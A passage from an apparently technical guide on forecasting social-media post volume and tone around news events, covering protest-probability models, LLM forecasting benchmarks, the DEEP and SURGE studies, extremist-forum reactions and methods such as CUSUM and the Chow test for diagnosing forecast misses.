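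To test the system, the researchers chose 29 traffic spikes between March and July 2025 whose causes they had confirmed from sources such as news articles, release calendars and network operators' blogs. Each spike lasted at least 20 minutes and rose at least two standard deviations above normal. The system had found the matching event in 57 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on which of three content delivery networks (which store and deliver websites, games and video) carried the traffic. Each network had about ten spikes, so one event can change its percentage by roughly ten points.

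The result measures only coverage. The researchers did not count how many of the 10,000 events were followed by no spike, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Spikes with a publicly documented cause may also be the easiest to find in public discussion. The prototype did not forecast how much traffic each event would bring. Such a system could give someone forecasting posts a list of candidate dates, but another model would have to predict the size of the reaction.

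Nearly half of the film and television events appeared in Reddit threads a month before they happened, while sports events usually appeared closer to the date. The system missed some spikes because it had not yet collected the relevant discussion, and others because the event came without warning.

An unexpected event can also create scheduled ones. After the Pope died in April 2025, his funeral, the papal election and two postponed football matches all caused traffic spikes. A forecaster should therefore update the calendar before every forecast. If a postponed match were left on its original date, the model would predict a spike on the wrong day and miss the real one.

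### Probabilities from protest-forecasting models

For events without a set date, the forecaster needs the probability that they will happen in the relevant period. Deng and Ning distinguish the lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks) from the window in which the event may occur. For example, if there is a 30 per cent chance of a protest at some point next week, the chance of one on Thursday is usually lower.

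The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Another common measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen day with the event than to a randomly chosen day without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

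Daily forecasts of unrest are only moderately accurate. In *From Seasonality to Semantics*, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) forecast whether social conflict would block any of six main road corridors in Bolivia, one to seven days ahead. They tested their models on 1,762 days between August 2021 and June 2026. Their preferred model combined seasonal patterns with the content of news headlines and had a one-day Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.247 for seasonal patterns alone. Roadblocks occurred on about 40 per cent of days, so forecasting a 40 per cent chance every day would have scored about 0.24.

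The news model's AUC fell from 0.677 for forecasts one day ahead to 0.578 for seven days ahead. SARIMA, a version of ARIMA with a repeating cycle, used only past roadblocks and had a higher AUC at both horizons, 0.704 and 0.606. But its probabilities were too extreme, and the news model had the better Brier score at every horizon. At one threshold, the news model predicted 78 per cent of roadblocks, and 51 per cent of its warnings were right, compared with about 40 per cent if it had warned every day. The researchers chose the threshold using the test days, so the model's figures are somewhat optimistic.

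A model can rank risks well and still give poor probabilities. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares a neural network called HydraNet with a forecast of no change over 36 months. For violence involving a state, HydraNet's AUC was 0.943 against 0.70, but its Brier score was slightly worse, 0.012 against 0.010. A forecaster can use the ranking to choose which places to watch, but needs accurate probabilities when multiplying them by an expected number of posts.

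Delays in the input data can also rule out live use. According to *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025), recent ACLED records predicted the next day's protest activity well, and violent dispersal of protests was the strongest signal. But ACLED releases data weekly, so a live next-day model would need a faster source.

Protest models that themselves use social media pose another problem. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti describe earlier work that predicted Latin American protests from bursts of Twitter activity. A protest probability produced this way may add nothing to a forecast of tweets that already uses Twitter's history.

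### Probabilities from people and AI systems

Language models can estimate the chance of almost any event, but early ones did poorly on conflict. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether deaths in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level over the next 30 days. The models could not search for news. On 660 test cases, their F1 scores were 0.333 and 0.374. Always predicting escalation scored 0.333, and a logistic regression on eleven measures of recent violence scored 0.402. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least coverage, while GPT-4o predicted it in none of the 120 cases from the countries with the most.

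Adding recent ACLED counts to the prompts lowered the two scores to 0.168 and 0.252. The study also found that English-language coverage varied widely, from 0.29 articles per recorded conflict event in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. A system that relies on English news will therefore have far less information about each event in Myanmar.

Newer systems that search the web are much stronger on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. ForecastBench includes questions based on ACLED data. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this comparison and reports that language models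 have not matched superforecasters in the company's client work, although the sample is small and the company sells superforecasters' predictions.

Direct contests between AI systems and people avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting site that ran one such contest, reports that a team of ten AI systems scored an average of 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions in spring 2026. The gap had been 20.03 points in mid-2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. The spring questions ranged from geopolitics to Tesla deliveries, so the scores do not measure accuracy on protests.

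Performance on broad forecasting contests may not carry over to event counts. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an AI agent on 400 ForecastBench questions, half from prediction markets and half from data series such as ACLED. The scoring index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always forecasting 50 per cent scores 50. The agent scored 83.8 on market questions and 62.7 on data questions. It beat the market price by 2.3 points on the market questions and a historical rate by 4.5 points on the data questions, but only the second gain was statistically significant. The ACLED questions were about whether events would increase, or increase tenfold, within 30 days, and only 5 of 40 came true. Forecasting 12.5 per cent for all 40 would have given a Brier score of about 0.11, so a low Brier score on rare events does not by itself show skill.

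A forecaster with two probabilities for the same protest can combine them. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, use the formula

h = g + λ(f − g)

where g is the existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, f is the language model's forecast and λ is a weight estimated from past questions. If a statistical model gives a protest 30 per cent, a language model gives it 50 per cent and λ is 0.2, the combined probability is 34 per cent.

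On 4,974 questions, the best single language model had a Brier score about 25 per cent worse than the existing forecasts. A combination using four language models still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35 per cent, because some of the errors offset each other. The benefit of combining roughly halved when the language models saw the existing forecast before answering, so the forecaster should collect their probabilities without showing them that forecast.

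### From probabilities to a forecast of posts

After obtaining probabilities, the forecaster can run the model once for each scenario and report the results side by side. This invented example divides the earlier 30 per cent chance of a protest into two cases.

| Scenario | Probability | Posts that day |
|---|---|---|
| No protest | 70% | 10,000 |
| Peaceful protest | 25% | 50,000 |
| Protest with clashes | 5% | 110,000 |

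The average is still 25,000, but the table is much more useful for planning. Suppose an extra shift costs $1,000, and a surge without the extra staff costs $5,000. The shift is worth booking whenever the chance of a surge is above 20 per cent, so a 30 per cent chance is enough. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that a single probability is of little use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know what would make the outcome more or less likely and what the alternatives are. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the argument applies equally to forecasts by people.

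Each forecast is conditional on its scenario, and its quality depends on past examples. If the training data contain no clashes, the figure of 110,000 is little more than a guess.

A full distribution gives a probability for every possible count. The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) measures how well it fits the outcome:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual count, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E means the average over many draws. Lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error.

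In the simpler example, there is a 70 per cent chance of 10,000 posts and a 30 per cent chance of 60,000. If no protest happens, the first term is 0.3 × 50,000 = 15,000 and the second is 10,500, so the score is 4,500. If a protest happens, the score is 24,500. On average the distribution scores 10,500, compared with 15,000 for a forecast of 10,000 and 21,000 for a forecast of 25,000. Unlike either single-number forecast, it also shows that a spike is possible.

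The gain depends on the probability being right. In this example, the CRPS is 50,000 times the squared error of the protest probability. If the forecaster says 60 per cent when the true chance is 30, the average score rises to 15,000, no better than ignoring the protest. If each roadblock added 50,000 posts, improving the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.220, as in the Bolivian study, would reduce the CRPS by about 1,350 posts a day.

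*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) asked teams to predict deaths in armed conflict as sets of sampled values, because most earlier forecasts in the field gave single numbers without uncertainty. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), the challenge covered each month from July 2024 to June 2025, and teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known. Later data therefore could not leak into the forecasts. The organisers used CRPS, the ignorance score, which heavily penalises a forecast that gave the actual outcome almost no chance, and the mean interval score, which rewards narrow ranges that still contain the outcome.

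A forecaster can build a distribution of posts for the coming week by simulation:

1. Enter the scheduled events, then draw the unscheduled ones at random according to their probabilities.
2. Run the model with those events and add errors sampled from its past forecasts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and save each simulated week as a whole, so that a protest on Wednesday also raises Thursday's count.
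4. Report the median, several high percentiles and the share of weeks that contain a spike.

The last figure matters because daily percentiles can hide a risk spread over several days. If the chance of a protest is 5 per cent each day, the spike appears only above the 95th percentile of each day's forecast, and a model such as t₀ goes no higher than the 90th. A chart of daily medians and 90th percentiles would show seven calm days, even though about 30 per cent of the simulated weeks contain a protest.

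## Forecasting changes in tone as well as volume

Newsrooms and crisis teams often need to forecast the tone of posts as well as their number. **Tone** is the average attitude or emotion of the posts in a period. Once each post has a score, the models that forecast counts can also forecast tone, but a tone series is harder to build and easier to misread than a series of counts.

### Turning posts into a tone series

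The simplest method sorts posts into three classes. For SURGE, a benchmark of 67 public events, Su and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-32B to label each post positive, neutral or negative, and scored the labels +1, 0 and −1. The tone of period t is the average score:

s̄ₜ = (1/cₜ) Σ sₚ

where cₜ is the number of posts in the period and sₚ is the score of post p. A day with 50 positive, 30 neutral and 20 negative posts has a tone of (50 − 20)/100 = 0.3.

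Other researchers score each emotion separately. *DEEP* (La Gatta, Postiglione and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that estimates how strongly a text expresses each of 27 emotions, such as anger, grief and curiosity, and how neutral it is. Averaging each score over each day's posts gives 28 daily series.

The model's labels contain errors. Two people relabelled 3,000 SURGE posts without seeing them, then settled their disagreements. The model matched their final labels on 86.5 per cent of posts. Agreement was lowest, at 80 per cent, on political posts that the model had labelled negative, where sarcasm is common.

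Averaging removes much of the random error. Su and colleagues calculate that if one label in five is wrong and the errors are independent, the errors typically shift a period's tone by no more than √(0.8/cₜ), where cₜ is the number of posts in the period. That is 0.09 for 100 posts and 0.28 for ten. Some SURGE events have even fewer posts, such as China's Chang'e 6 Moon mission, with 75 posts over 24 days, or about three a day. Small samples vary even when every label is right. If 30 per cent of posters are positive, 40 per cent neutral and 30 per cent negative, the average of ten posts typically misses the true average by about 0.24. On a quiet topic, weekly tone is therefore usually a safer target than daily tone.

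Systematic classification errors do not cancel out when tone is averaged over many posts. If a classifier labels sarcasm as praise, tone will seem to improve during a scandal. Sentiment also differs from stance. Two people who condemn opposite sides in a war both score −1, so a fall in tone does not show which side is losing support.

### When the crowd changes

Tone can change because people's moods change or because different people are posting. For example, a news event might bring many newcomers to a topic.

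| Day | Regulars' posts | Regulars' tone | Newcomers' posts | Newcomers' tone | Overall tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 900 | +0.2 | 100 | −0.4 | +0.14 |
| Day of the event | 1,000 | +0.2 | 3,000 | −0.4 | −0.25 |

Overall tone falls by 0.39, although neither group's mood has changed. If w is a group's share of the posts and m its tone, the change in overall tone is

Δs̄ = Σ w̄ Δm + Σ m̄ Δw

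where the bars mark averages of the two days. The first sum measures changes of mood and the second measures changes in the crowd. Here the first is zero and the second is −0.13 for the regulars and −0.26 for the newcomers.

The people tweeting about a movement can change from one event to the next. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied tweets around four major events in the Black Lives Matter movement. More than a third of first-time participants took part again at the next event, but up to two thirds did not.

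The extremist-forum study, *Triggered*, measured the number of people posting separately from the number of posts per person. It used the previous 11 weeks and the same forum's earlier history to forecast what activity would have been without an event, then compared the forecast with actual activity in the following week. The table gives the increases for r/News, a mainstream Reddit community, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

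| Event | Forum | People posting | Posts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder of George Floyd, May 2020 | r/News | +125% | +16% |
| Murder of George Floyd, May 2020 | Stormfront | +21% | +31% |
| US Capitol riot, January 2021 | r/News | +121% | No significant change |
| US Capitol riot, January 2021 | Stormfront | +26% | +40% |

The paper's formula divides the increase by observed activity, which could not give figures above 100 per cent, so the reported increases are probably relative to the forecast. The Floyd figures may also include reactions to a shooting in Oakland four days later. Even so, the increase on r/News came mostly from new users, while Stormfront's existing users also posted much more. A rise in anger on r/News could therefore come largely from newcomers.

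A forecaster with account identifiers can separate posts by accounts active in the previous month from all other posts, forecast each group's volume and tone, and combine the results. Averaging one score per person instead of one per post also stops a few busy accounts from dominating the tone series.

### DEEP: forecasting emotions about #MeToo

La Gatta and colleagues developed DEEP with journalists who wanted to notice growing social movements early enough to write about them. It forecasts the volume and emotions of discussion one to seven days ahead. The test data were 433,016 Reddit posts and 121,849 news articles related to the #MeToo movement, from 1 September 2024 to 28 June 2025.

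Only 3,103 of the posts and 3,286 of the articles mention #MeToo. The researchers found the rest through words that often appear alongside it. The loosest group, texts containing at least 10 per cent of those words, makes up 63 per cent of the Reddit posts and 92 per cent of the articles. The system gives each text a weight based partly on how closely it relates to the movement, but most of the data concern wider subjects such as gender equality and violence.

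The model is a transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each past day, and it uses the previous 28 days. The inputs are volume, emotions, themes chosen by journalists, the day of the week, the month and event features. For the event features, the team took notable events from onthisday.com, which lists them by date, and labelled each by hand with a type and an expected impact. Each combination of type and impact became a column marking the days when such an event occurred.

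DEEP produces a probability distribution for each target, but La Gatta and colleagues scored it on three classes. A value counts as a rise if it is more than two standard deviations above its average over a 28-day window, as a fall if it is more than two below, and otherwise as no change. If a topic averaged 100 posts a day with a standard deviation of 20, more than 140 posts would count as a rise and fewer than 60 as a fall.

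The researchers calculated F1 for each class and averaged the three. These are the results one day ahead.

| Target | F1 on Reddit | F1 on news |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 27 emotions | 0.797 | 0.930 |
| Anger | 0.768 | 0.940 |
| Grief | 0.939 | 0.935 |
| Approval, the lowest emotion on both | 0.670 | 0.774 |
| Number of posts or articles | 0.852 | 0.811 |
| Speed of change in that number | 0.612 | 0.788 |

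Emotions were easier to forecast in news than on Reddit, which La Gatta and colleagues attribute to the more formal and focused language of news articles. The number of posts was easier to forecast on Reddit.

The scores are high, but the main text reports no simple baseline for comparison. The shifted baseline, which would forecast that tomorrow's class will be the same as today's, could do well if emotions stay high or low for several days. Another baseline would forecast no change every day. The main text does not give the share of unchanged days, but according to the paper, its threshold corresponds to a 95 per cent interval. If 95 per cent of days were unchanged, the no-change forecast would be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with DEEP's average accuracy of 82 per cent on Reddit and 94 per cent on news. The no-change forecast's averaged F1 would be only about 0.32, because it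 would miss every rise and fall.

The paper also does not report an ablation of the event features, so its results are not evidence that events helped. It describes its online appendix as containing the feature formulas, search terms, organisations involved and further charts from the case study, but mentions neither of these tests.

The main text also does not describe how the researchers split the data into training and test periods. All 54 published accuracy scores for emotions equal, to three decimal places, a whole number of correct answers out of 281, so each score probably rests on 281 forecasts. If the model made one forecast a day, the test would have covered nearly all of the dataset's 301 days, and the model would have trained on many of the same days unless the researchers refitted it repeatedly.

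The event labels raise a similar problem. The team compiled them from a record of past events, and someone who knows how much discussion an event caused may rate its impact differently from a journalist estimating it beforehand. The formula also lets the model use events from within the forecast period. If the test did this for sudden events, the results are conditional forecasts, which assume those events were known in advance. The labelled events end in February 2025, four months before the data do.

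The paper reports some results inconsistently. The conclusion gives an average emotion F1 of 0.745 on Reddit and 0.912 on news, but the table gives 0.797 and 0.930. Including the table's two volume rows in the averages would give 0.793 and 0.921, so that does not explain the difference. For nervousness on Reddit, the text gives a precision of 0.920 and a recall of 0.738, while the table gives 0.853 and 0.840.

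At longer horizons, precision for rises and falls generally improved on Reddit, while results on news were mixed. The Reddit result is surprising because forecasts usually get worse further ahead. La Gatta and colleagues suggest that emotions on Reddit shift more predictably over several days. But precision can also improve when a model predicts fewer rises and falls, and the main text doesn't report recall beyond one day.

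A case study used DEEP to forecast Reddit discussion of the criminal case against the musician Sean Combs after his arrest on 17 September 2024 and after Cassie Ventura's testimony on 13 May 2025. A jury later cleared Combs of the most serious charges and convicted him of two others. DEEP correctly forecast that curiosity would rise after both events, and that confusion would fall after the arrest and rise after the testimony, but it got the size of the changes wrong. Four correct directions are weak evidence, especially since the researchers chose the examples. The data begin only 16 days before the arrest, which is too short a period to fill the 28-day lookback or train a model, so the September forecast almost certainly came from a model trained on later data.

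### SURGE: tone and volume across 67 events

SURGE includes the simple forecasts that DEEP's main text lacks. Su and colleagues counted posts and measured tone in steps of one day, 12 hours and six hours. Fifty-five events were long enough for daily forecasts, 64 for 12-hour forecasts and 67 for six-hour ones. All forecasts extend a week ahead.

The table compares repeating the last observed value with using the best of eight trained models. The best model is chosen separately for each column and row by its test score, which favours the trained models. Errors are in standard deviations of each event's training data, so events of different sizes count equally.

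| Target and time step | Absolute error, last value | Absolute error, best trained model | Squared error, last value | Squared error, best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 1 day | 0.115 | 0.117 | 0.153 | 0.122 |
| Volume, 12 hours | 0.076 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.083 |
| Volume, 6 hours | 0.068 | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Tone, 1 day | 0.465 | 0.497 | 1.060 | 0.849 |
| Tone, 12 hours | 0.403 | 0.428 | 1.119 | 0.932 |
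| Tone, 6 hours | 0.379 | 0.398 | 1.057 | 0.859 |

Repeating the last value had a lower absolute error than the trained models for daily volume and for tone at every time step. The trained models had a lower squared error throughout because they made fewer very large misses.

Two features of the benchmark favour a forecast that repeats the last value. The test covers the last fifth of each event, when discussion has often faded and changes little. The benchmark also fills periods without posts by copying the last observed value, for both volume and tone, and the repeating forecast predicts these copies well by construction. The Chang'e 6 series has 93 six-hour periods and only 75 posts, so at least 18 of its values are copies.

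Tone was much harder to forecast than volume. Always forecasting the event's average tone would give a squared error of about 1 if the test period resembled the training period. The best trained model had a squared error of 0.849 on daily tone, perhaps 15 per cent lower.

In the tests with text, Su and colleagues gave the three existing text models and CMA, their own reference design, up to nine posts a day, arranged either in time order or in reply chains. These are the absolute errors for daily tone.

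| Model | No text | Posts in time order | Posts in reply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-TSF | 0.552 | 0.536 | 0.508 |
| GPT4MTS | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.607 |
| CAMEF | 0.686 | 0.675 | 0.664 |
| CMA | 0.297 | 0.275 | 0.266 |

Reply chains reduced the error by 8 per cent for MM-TSF and 10 per cent for CMA. The improvement for GPT4MTS was under 1 per cent, and CAMEF's 3 per cent was no larger than the variation between its training runs. Even without text, CMA had a lower error than the 0.465 from repeating the last value, so most of its advantage over that baseline came from the rest of its design. On the 5 per cent of days with the highest share of replies, CMA's error was 0.588 with reply chains and 0.587 without text. For volume, all four models had at least twice the error of repeating the last value, with or without text.

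This text comes from the discussion itself, so it counts as history and not as an event signal. A forecaster could test outside news by adding articles about the same events to SURGE's dated series.

Another test held out all the events in one category and trained on the other four. The table gives absolute errors for daily forecasts by CMA and PatchTST, a transformer that uses only numbers.

| Category held out | Volume, PatchTST | Volume, CMA | Tone, PatchTST | Tone, CMA |
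|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.882 | 0.373 |
| Political events | 0.331 | 0.392 | 0.705 | 0.344 |
| Social movements | 0.257 | 0.247 | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Technology | 0.275 | 0.319 | 0.711 | 0.266 |
| Sports and entertainment | 0.213 | 0.226 | 0.599 | 0.240 |

All eight models in this test had their highest volume error on political events and their highest tone error on natural disasters. The paper's text describes social movements as the easiest category for tone, but seven of the eight models had their lowest tone error on sports and entertainment. PatchTST had the lowest average volume error, while GPT4TS, which had the lowest absolute error when forecasting the later part of familiar events, ranked seventh. The results do not include the last-value forecast, so they do not show whether any of the trained models would beat it on a new kind of event.

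The categories are also loose. "Natural disasters" includes a bridge collapse and a plane crash, and "social movements" includes the death of Queen Elizabeth II and Will Smith's slap at the Oscars. Su and colleagues found two common patterns of attention, an early burst that fades quickly and a longer discussion that repeatedly picks up again, but these only partly matched the categories. To forecast a new event, it might be better to train on past events with a similar pattern than on those with the same label.

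### How news and Reddit respond to political events

Before adding an event column, a forecaster can check how the platform has responded to similar events. In *SMART*, La Gatta, Postiglione and colleagues (2026) did this for #MeToo and Black Lives Matter using more than 2.7 million Reddit posts and 1 million news articles. Journalists on the team chose 36 US political events that took place between September 2024 and August 2025 from the same website that supplied DEEP's events.

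News volume rose around these events. Coverage related to Black Lives Matter was 28.5 per cent higher from seven days before an event to seven days after than in comparable periods without one. For #MeToo, the increase was 23.8 per cent within ten days of an event, but not significant within seven. Reddit volume did not change significantly within one, three or five days, and was 6.6 to 9.5 per cent lower within seven and ten days. Neither news nor Reddit volume was consistently higher before events than after them.

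La Gatta and colleagues suggest that major political news draws attention away from the movements on Reddit, but the only significant falls for individual events came from three dates in November 2024.

| Event | #MeToo on Reddit | Black Lives Matter on Reddit | If no posts were collected from 31 October to 13 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential election, 5 November | −85.8% | −86.8% | −87% |
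| Appointments to lead the new efficiency department, 12 November | −58.4% | −58.7% | −60% |
| Republican control of the House, 14 November | −47.4% | −49.1% | −47% |

The last column is calculated from the dates. Each window has 15 days, and a two-week gap in the data would remove 13, nine and seven of them. The match is close for both movements, so a failure in data collection is a plausible alternative to a change in behaviour. In the other 33 windows, Reddit volume averaged about 6 per cent above the baseline for each movement. A forecaster using these data should check the total number of Reddit posts collected during the possible gap before assigning political events a negative effect.

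The list's 36 windows also cover 240 of the year's 365 days, leaving only 125 for comparison, and many of the windows overlap. Four events in June 2025, all connected with immigration raids or protests against the Trump administration, each coincided with a rise of 57 to 78 per cent in #MeToo news. Their windows share most of their days, so they are closer to one surge than four. The Combs trial was under way at the same time but is not on the list.

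Only 30 of the 144 combinations of event, movement and source showed a significant change in volume. The average emotional intensity of posts and articles did not rise around events in either source, and on Reddit the #MeToo discussion became less emotional. A single "political event" column is therefore likely to be a weak predictor. A better starting point would be separate columns for events that directly concern the movement, with separate effects for each platform and emotion.

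### How extremist forums respond to violence and news

*Triggered* compared Stormfront and r/News with Incels, a misogynistic forum. The data run from 2018 to 2024 for the two extremist forums and to 2022 for r/News. The researchers examined 36 events, mostly attacks linked to far-right or misogynistic ideologies. Activity rose significantly after nine of them on Stormfront, nine of the 26 with data on r/News, and one on Incels. Several of the attacks had links to incel ideology, but the study covered only the week after each event, so it would miss a reaction that began later, once the attacker's motive became known.

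As a placebo test, the researchers placed invented events three weeks before the real ones. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, their method detected a significant change in the number of people posting on Stormfront for 20 per cent of the invented dates. At the 99 per cent level, which they used for the main results, it did so for 5.7 per cent.

The researchers ran Granger tests on GDELT's daily counts of news mentions for 50 politically prominent people. Coverage of George Floyd helped predict more people posting, more posts per person and more anger on r/News. The number of people posting there also helped predict later coverage of Floyd, so the influence may run both ways. On Stormfront, coverage of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris helped predict posts per person. The researchers found no such link on Incels for any of the 50 people.

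News predicted tone much less well than volume. The study tracked sentiment and six emotions, which makes about 1,050 possible combinations of person, forum and tone measure, though the researchers dropped series that failed statistical checks. Only three combinations passed the test, all on r/News. Coverage of Floyd was linked to anger, and coverage of the politician Pete Buttigieg was linked to both anger and sentiment, but the sentiment result failed a later check on the model's errors.

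For forecasting volume on Stormfront or r/News, it is worth testing whether adding news coverage of individual figures improves on a forecast from past activity alone. Such coverage is less promising for forecasting tone, and for Incels the sensible default is a forecast from past activity alone.

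## Finding out why a forecast missed

A large error needs a diagnosis only if it is unusual. If errors of that size turned up once a month in testing, another one is weak evidence of a new problem. In an unusual miss, activity may jump while the event record is empty, stay flat after a major event, or stop responding to events as it did in training, and each pattern suggests different causes.

### A spike with no recorded event

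A forecast may have missed because the event record omitted an event or dated it wrongly, so that is the first thing to check. If a search of the news finds no such event, the cause is probably something on the platform itself.

| Possible cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing event | Search local-language news for that day and the day before | Add the event, and a new source if this keeps happening |
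| Sharing between users | Plot original posts and reshares separately | None before the spike; afterwards, update the forecast with the first hours of activity |
| Change in ranking | See whether unrelated topics jumped on the same day | Forecast the topic's share of all activity, and refit the model |
| Coordinated campaign | Look for near-identical posts, accounts created in the same week, or a few accounts producing most posts | Count those accounts separately |

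Once a burst is over, a high share of its posts falling at the peak suggests that outside news caused it. Crane and Sornette used this test for videos, and *Self-organization on social media* (2014) applies it to keywords.

Fujita, Medvedev and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media*, developed a method that needs only the time of each post. It models the posting rate as

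λ(t) = exp(γ(t) + α Σ h(t − tₖ))

where γ(t) is the outside influence, α is the strength with which earlier posts prompt new ones, and h makes the effect of each post fade. If the best fit has a constant γ and a positive α, the burst came from inside the platform. If γ varies and α is zero, it came from outside. The method correctly identified outside, inside and mixed causes in simulated data. In a mixed case where reactions faded over 300 seconds, it still detected both influences when the researchers assumed values from 10 to 600 seconds.

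They then applied it to three separate weeks from a collection of 13.4 million tweets with the hashtag #bitcoin. Large peaks came from retweets, and the estimated outside influence stayed close to the rate of original tweets. Plotting original posts and reshares separately is a reasonable shortcut for estimating outside influence, but it can mislead, because a person who retweets a newspaper's breaking story is passing on outside news. Original tweets were a small part of the Venezuelan activity, yet the largest bursts of activity there coincided with events in the country. A jump in original posts just before the reshares is a reason to search the news again.

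Changes to a platform's ranking algorithm leave less evidence than some other causes of a missed forecast. *OmniTrend* (2026) treats a post's engagement as a mixture of how appealing its content is and how widely the platform shows it. A new ranking algorithm changes how widely the post is shown but not how appealing it is. Iamnitchi and colleagues trained a separate model for each platform and topic, partly so that the models would implicitly learn how each platform promotes content. That works only while the platform's rules stay as they were during training. Some platform changes have public dates, such as YouTube's 2021 decision to hide dislike counts, and a forecaster can mark those dates in the data.

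Campaigns are difficult to identify because genuine supporters also copy slogans and post at agreed times. Removing the suspected accounts from the training data stops a model from learning that spikes of that size happen without events, but removing them does not help predict the next campaign, since the organisers choose when it starts.

### An event with no spike

People may simply be tired of the story. Myers, Zhu and Leskovec (2012), in *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks*, estimated how the chance that a Twitter user posts a link changes with each encounter:

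η(x) = (ρ₁/ρ₂) x e^(1 − x/ρ₂)

Here η(x) is the chance of posting right after the x-th exposure. It peaks at ρ₁ when x equals ρ₂. For links to news articles, ρ₁ averaged 0.0013 and ρ₂ averaged 3.21. With these values, the chance falls to 38 per cent of its maximum by the tenth exposure and 3 per cent by the twentieth. Across all the links in the study, the most common value of ρ₂ was 1, so the chance of posting often began to fall after a single exposure.

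The curve describes repeated exposure to one link, but readers may also react less to a new protest, even though it is a different story. To check, the forecaster can list similar events in date order with the number of extra posts that followed each. If three protests brought 50,000, 30,000 and 18,000 extra posts, and the decline continues at the same rate, the fourth would bring about 11,000. A model that gives every protest the same effect would forecast about 33,000. If there are enough past events, adding a column that counts similar events in the previous 30 days lets the model reduce the effect of repeated events.

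Another story may also have drawn the audience away. Iamnitchi and colleagues observed that topics with a wide audience could die out quickly as newer ones arose. A forecaster can check whether other topics on the platform rose on the day the expected spike failed to appear, and can then add the largest unrelated story's share of the day's news as an input. This input will help only with competing stories that begin before the forecast, and large rival stories may be too rare for the model to estimate their effect.

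Sometimes a forecast misses because the event caused a spike in a different community. Dutta and colleagues found that new seasons of the television series *Black Mirror* brought regular spikes in Reddit activity about the show across the site and in the show's own community, but not in r/AskReddit or r/conspiracy. The remedy is to estimate a separate event effect for each community.

The reaction can also come much later. India's withdrawal of high-value banknotes in November 2016 caused an immediate spike on Reddit and more large spikes during the 2019 parliamentary elections. A model with a lag of a few days would not explain the later spikes unless a forecaster added the election to the calendar.

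### A relation that held in training and then broke

A model fitted to one crisis relies on the same people continuing to react to the same things, but on some platforms the active users change quickly. In the East African data, at least 90 per cent of the YouTube users active on each test day had not appeared in the training period.

Reactions also change over longer periods. In *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) predicted which Reddit posts from 2021 to 2023 would go viral. Telling the model the year of each post helped more than telling it which subjects were attracting attention on Wikipedia. The researchers attribute the gain to substantial changes in engagement from year to year. They split the posts at random between training and testing, so the model had trained on posts from 2023 when it predicted others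 from that year. A live forecaster in January 2023 would have had no such examples.

The forecaster should plot the total number of records in the event database before concluding that people reacted differently. When GDELT adds news outlets, posts per article fall even if people react exactly as before.

A running total of the errors can reveal a break that no single day makes obvious. The **CUSUM** method (short for cumulative sum) divides each day's error by the usual size of the errors to give zₜ, then calculates

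Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when S passes 4. Suppose the forecasts start to run low, and z on seven consecutive days is 0.2, −0.5, 1.5, 1.2, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.6. No error reaches twice the usual size, but S rises from 0 on the second day to 5.0 on the seventh. A second total with the signs reversed catches forecasts that run high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the two totals together give a false alarm about once every 168 days. Errors in social-media forecasts have more extreme values than a bell curve, so it is sensible to cap z at about 2. Otherwise one missed spike can set off the alarm.

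The Chow test checks a suspected date. The forecaster fits the regression once to all the data and once to each side of the date, then compares the sums of squared errors:

F = [(S_all − S_before − S_after)/k] / [(S_before + S_after)/(n − 2k)]

where k is the number of coefficients and n the number of days. With three coefficients and 60 days, suppose the separate fits reduce the total squared error from 100 to 80. Then F is 4.5, well above the usual threshold of about 2.8. That threshold applies only if the forecaster had a reason for the date beforehand, such as a platform's announcement. Someone who tries every date in the middle 70 per cent of the data and keeps the best one needs an F of about 4.7, so the same result would fall just short.

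**Rolling re-estimation** reduces the forecast errors caused by a break. The forecaster refits the model every day or week using only the most recent data, so older data stops affecting the estimates. Suppose each article brought 2 extra posts for the first 100 days and 0.5 after that. The table shows the estimates 20 days after the change, assuming the number of articles varies by about the same amount throughout.

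| Data used | Estimated posts per article | Random error, compared with using all days |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 days | 1.75 | 1.0 times |
| Last 40 days | 1.25 | 1.7 times |
| Last 20 days | 0.50 | 2.4 times |

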